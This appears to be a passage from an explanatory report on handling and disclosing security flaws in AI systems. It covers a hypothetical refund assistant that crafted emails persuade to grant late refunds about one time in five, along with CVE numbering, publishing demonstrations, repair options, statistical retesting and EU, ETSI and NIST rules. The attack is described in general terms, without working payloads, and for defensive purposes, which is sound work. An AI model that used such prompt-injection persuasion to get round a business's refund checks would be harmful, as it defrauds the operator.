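| Closure | Every server has the new version, and the attack fails | The success rate is low, and somebody accepts the remaining risk |

### Where models strain the routine

The refund flaw has no single owner. The developer trained the original model, the shop chain fine-tuned it, and many other companies may have done the same. The finder has no list of those companies, and the developer cannot recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

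Results also vary between runs. Zafran, a security company, points out that traditional schemes assume a clear cause, reproducible steps, a list of affected versions and a vendor who can fix the problem. If the refund attack works one time in five, a developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After ten tries, the chance is still 11%. A useful report therefore identifies the exact model, settings and system prompt, and gives the number of attempts and successes.

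Maintainers have little time for findings they cannot reproduce. At a July 2026 forum held by the CVE Program (2026), speakers complained of duplicates, false alarms and long AI-written reports. They asked for short reports with a demonstration, tests and, if possible, a proposed patch. A maintainer who tries the refund attack only once could easily dismiss it as another false alarm.

Flaws are also hard to number when a model has many copies. Under the 2020 CVE rules that Spring and colleagues describe, a flaw in a communications protocol gets a single number if there is no secure way to use the protocol, because every product that implements it necessarily has the flaw. Fine-tuned copies of a downloaded model also share a source, but each may have different flaws, so the shop chain could not use a number for the original model to determine whether its own assistant was vulnerable. A vulnerability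 scanner would not help either, because no public list includes the chain's model.

People may also disagree about whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. The model's developer could reply that the model is meant to be helpful and that the shop chain should have checked the dates in ordinary code. NVIDIA would probably agree, since it argues that most such flaws are flaws in the application. The developer would have a point, but the shop chain would still want to know that the model is easy to persuade.

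Under the CVE Program's dispute procedure, MITRE can issue a number if someone successfully challenges another body's refusal. MITRE says this is common when that body has a "bug bar", a minimum level of risk below which it issues no numbers. According to CVE Board minutes from October 2025, participants disagreed about how to handle disputes that nobody can settle. Some wanted a group with several perspectives to decide, while others preferred to publish both views and let users judge.

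### Who should hear about a flaw

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Securing AI* that people who find flaws in machine-learning systems should tell users as well as vendors. Its main reason is that vendors often cannot or will not repair a model completely. Users of such a model are like people who still run Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it. They have to protect themselves, which they can't do unless they know about the flaw.

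CSET also wants finders to include working demonstrations more often. The owner of ordinary software can usually check for a flaw without exploiting it, for example by looking at the version number, but the owner of a fine-tuned model may have to try the attack. A demonstration also shows whether an attack works outside the laboratory. Laboratory researchers often ignore obstacles such as changes in lighting or the need to get access to the system. CSET considers the danger of publishing demonstrations modest, because attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and often fail.

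The case against publishing demonstrations is stronger for models than for ordinary software. Once a software patch exists, a published exploit threatens only people who haven't installed the patch. A model flaw may never be completely repaired, so a published attack could remain useful for as long as anyone runs the model. Attackers can also use it to develop new attacks. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks worked by repeatedly improving earlier attempts, and Dong and colleagues' tool found new flaws by starting from published ones.

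CSET's point about brittle attacks is also less convincing for language models. Its examples of practical obstacles include lighting, noisy data transmission and redundant sensors, which matter for a camera but not for an assistant that reads email. Anyone can copy and send a malicious sentence, and an attack that fails four times in five is still worth repeating if each attempt takes no effort.

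Secrecy has limits too, because attackers can practise on any model they can download. Users may also ignore a warning without evidence, especially if the product has done well in tests, as Claude Code's Auto Mode had before an outside researcher demonstrated an attack.

A reasonable compromise is to give the working demonstration to the developer and to companies that use the model, and publish only the type of flaw, the conditions, the success rate and the available protections. The GitLab record is similar in that it is public, but its link to the researcher's technical report requires permission. Musser and colleagues recommend that companies using AI make arrangements to share information about threats, and people who find flaws could send demonstrations to such a group. But the group could easily leave out a small company, and a leak becomes more likely as more members join.

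### CVE numbers and severity scores in 2026

Spring and colleagues explain that when US security rules tell federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in NIST's database, which requires a CVE number. Even a serious model flaw can therefore fall outside the duty to patch if it has no CVE number.

Besides its draft playbook on AI flaws, the CVE Program in 2026 changed how it handles flaws that AI discovers, whether or not they are in AI systems. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI and Anthropic received temporary authority to assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models find in certain software.

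The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets the conditions for an initial six months. A person must validate each finding, and the AI company must provide reproducible evidence and notify the supplier before publication. If the supplier cannot issue CVE numbers and nobody else has issued one within 72 hours, the AI company may assign the number and publish the record. Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a project at weekends, although companies are also supposed to avoid exposing users to unpatched flaws unnecessarily.

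Until April 2026, NIST gave every submitted flaw its own severity score, even when the body that issued the flaw's number had already supplied one. It no longer does this routinely, though anyone can request a score. A user who looks up a new flaw may therefore see only one score, with no second opinion to compare it with. When both scores exist, the vendor's is sometimes the higher one, as it was for EchoLeak.

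NIST also moved its backlog of unanalysed flaws from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Some older flaws in AI software may therefore never get the list of affected products that scanners rely on.

A severity score is a poor guide to the refund flaw because one number cannot show that an attack works 20% of the time on one copy of a model and 2% on another. A newer US directive for federal agencies uses other criteria. According to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*, these are whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain.

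The shop chain does not have to follow that directive, but the criteria are useful. If outsiders can reach the cache server, its flaw should be fixed first, because an attacker could automate the attack and take over the machine. The refund flaw gives an attacker less control, but anyone with an email account can reach it. The government's catalogue of exploited flaws covers only those with CVE numbers, which the refund flaw lacks, so the company has to look for signs of exploitation in its own refund records.

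### Comparing repairs

The cache flaw needs a patch. The company has more choices for the refund flaw, and most of them leave the model as easy to persuade as before. The times below are rough estimates for a company like the shop chain.

| Repair | Time | Cost | Side effects | Does it remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching code | Hours to install, but days or months until a patch exists | Staff time and testing | May break software that depends on the old version | Usually, if the fault is in the code |
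| Retraining the model | Days to weeks | Computing time, new examples and a full retest | May make ordinary answers worse | Seldom completely |
| Filtering inputs or outputs | Hours to days | Low at first, then regular upkeep | Blocks some genuine customers | No |
| Removing a permission | Hours | Extra work for employees | The assistant can do less | No, but it prevents the harm that needed the permission |
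| Restoring an earlier version | Minutes to hours, if the company kept it | Low | Loses later improvements and may bring back old flaws | Only if the earlier version did not have the flaw |
| Withdrawing the feature | Minutes | Lost service and more work for employees | Customers wait longer | No, but attackers cannot use the flaw while the feature is off |

Patches can arrive within days, as LMCache's did, or take months, as EchoLeak's did. AI may make patches faster to write. At the CVE Program's forum, a speaker from the bank Capital One said that about 80% of AI-generated fixes needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. A speaker from the technology company Broadcom warned that AI can find a real flaw and still recommend a weak repair. Ma and colleagues' trial of automated repair is another reason for such caution.

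Retraining is the only repair in the table that is meant to make the model itself harder to persuade, and its effects are the hardest to predict. If the new training examples all resemble the 12 successful emails, the model may learn to reject those emails and little else. It may also learn to reject similar emails from honest customers.

Restoring an earlier model is very effective if a recent retraining caused the problem. It does not help if the original downloaded model has the same weakness, and it does not remove false notes or other poisoned memory. The assessor can check which stored versions have the weakness by running the same emails through each one.

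Musser and colleagues note that removing a model from a complex system may change the rest of the system in ways that are hard to foresee. For example, if the shop chain switches off automatic refunds, the queue for human staff will grow, and tired employees may approve bad requests too.

These repairs work best in combination. On the day of the report, the company can take away the assistant's permission to issue refunds. Within a week or so, its programmers can add a check of the purchase date to the payment system, which prevents late refunds whatever the model produces. The company can then restore the permission. It can also add examples to the next monthly retraining, but it does not have to wait for that before restoring the permission.

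The plan for the cache server is simpler. The company immediately blocks outside connections to the server and installs the patch when one is available. If the project has a long backlog, the block may have to stay in place for months.

### Retesting a system whose answers vary

To retest the cache flaw, the assessor checks the version on every server and repeats the attack, along with a few variants. One attempt per variant is usually enough, though a few ordinary flaws, such as race conditions, need repeated attempts.

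The refund flaw always needs repeated attempts. The assessor can reuse the formula for repeated attacks, in which (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that n attempts all fail. To have at most a 5% chance of being fooled by luck, the assessor chooses n so that this is no more than 0.05:

| Success rate the assessor wants to rule out | Attempts needed, all of them failures |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
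| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Fourteen failures in a row are therefore good evidence that the success rate is no longer 20%. They do not show that the flaw is gone, because an attack that still works 5% of the time would fail 14 times in a row in about half of such tests. To be confident that the rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 attempts without a success.

The assessor should send, say, 60 variants of the email five times each rather than the same email 300 times, because repeating one prompt injection reveals little about others. The variants can differ in wording, language, product and type of customer. Somebody other than the person who made the repair should write at least some of them and keep them secret until the test. Otherwise the repair may work only on the test cases. A tester who knows how the repair works should also try to get around it.

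Testers should also run the old version through the same test. If the original emails no longer succeed about a fifth of the time against it, something is wrong with the test. For example, a spam filter may be stopping the emails before they reach the model, in which case the repaired version would pass whether or not the repair worked.

The assessor should test both versions with the settings that customers will get. Many systems choose each word partly at random. Switching this off would make the results repeatable, but would test only one of the many answers the model might give.

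The assessor then checks that the assistant still does its normal job. Suppose the old version handles 470 of 500 genuine emails correctly and the repaired version handles 455. To judge whether this drop of three percentage points could be chance, the assessor compares the results email by email. Suppose the repair corrected five answers and spoiled 20. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among 25 changes would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so the repair has almost certainly made the assistant worse at ordinary work. Running the old version twice on the same emails would show how many answers change without any repair.

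If the attack still succeeds in 2 of 300 attempts, the company has to decide whether that is acceptable. An attacker who sends 100 emails would have about an even chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. That risk would be too high if the assistant could issue refunds without further checks, but it may be tolerable if the payment system rejects late refunds anyway. The assessor should record the final success rate, the protections that make it acceptable, the person who accepted the risk and the date of the next test.

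### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting flaws. Where appropriate, the protections must include measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate or a required number of test attempts.

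Article 15 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it in an amending law that, according to Cooley, entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says lawmakers rushed the change through because the original deadline was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products under EU safety law. A shop's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but a system the same company used to choose among job applicants could be.

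A European standard already covers a wider range of systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, sets basic security requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to do the same. The standard is not a law, but ETSI designed it to support the AI Act's security provisions. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), experts at two other European standards bodies are responsible for the standards that will underpin the Act, so following EN 304 223 may not be enough to satisfy Article 15.

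The standard grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is voluntary. Several of the Code's provisions bear directly on the refund flaw:

- Developers and the companies that operate AI systems must publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities.
- A developer who cannot resolve a threat must tell the operators, who must tell their users.
- Operators should be able to restore a known good state.
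- Developers should test a major update as if it were a new model.

The Code uses "must" (written as "shall") for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Its provision about unresolved threats is close to CSET's proposal. For the shop chain, it would mean telling customers about a weakness that could affect them, but not how to exploit it.

If retraining counts as a major update, the last provision would have the shop chain repeat its security tests after every monthly retraining. The UK Code only recommends these new tests, but AI News reports that the ETSI standard counts retraining as a major update and requires them.

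In the United States, NIST is preparing control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The title says "Super Intelligence" because an executive order required federal agencies to use that term instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

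As of late October 2026, the project had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no finished overlay. NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. NIST says organisations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so even the finished overlays would not require the shop chain to retest its assistant.
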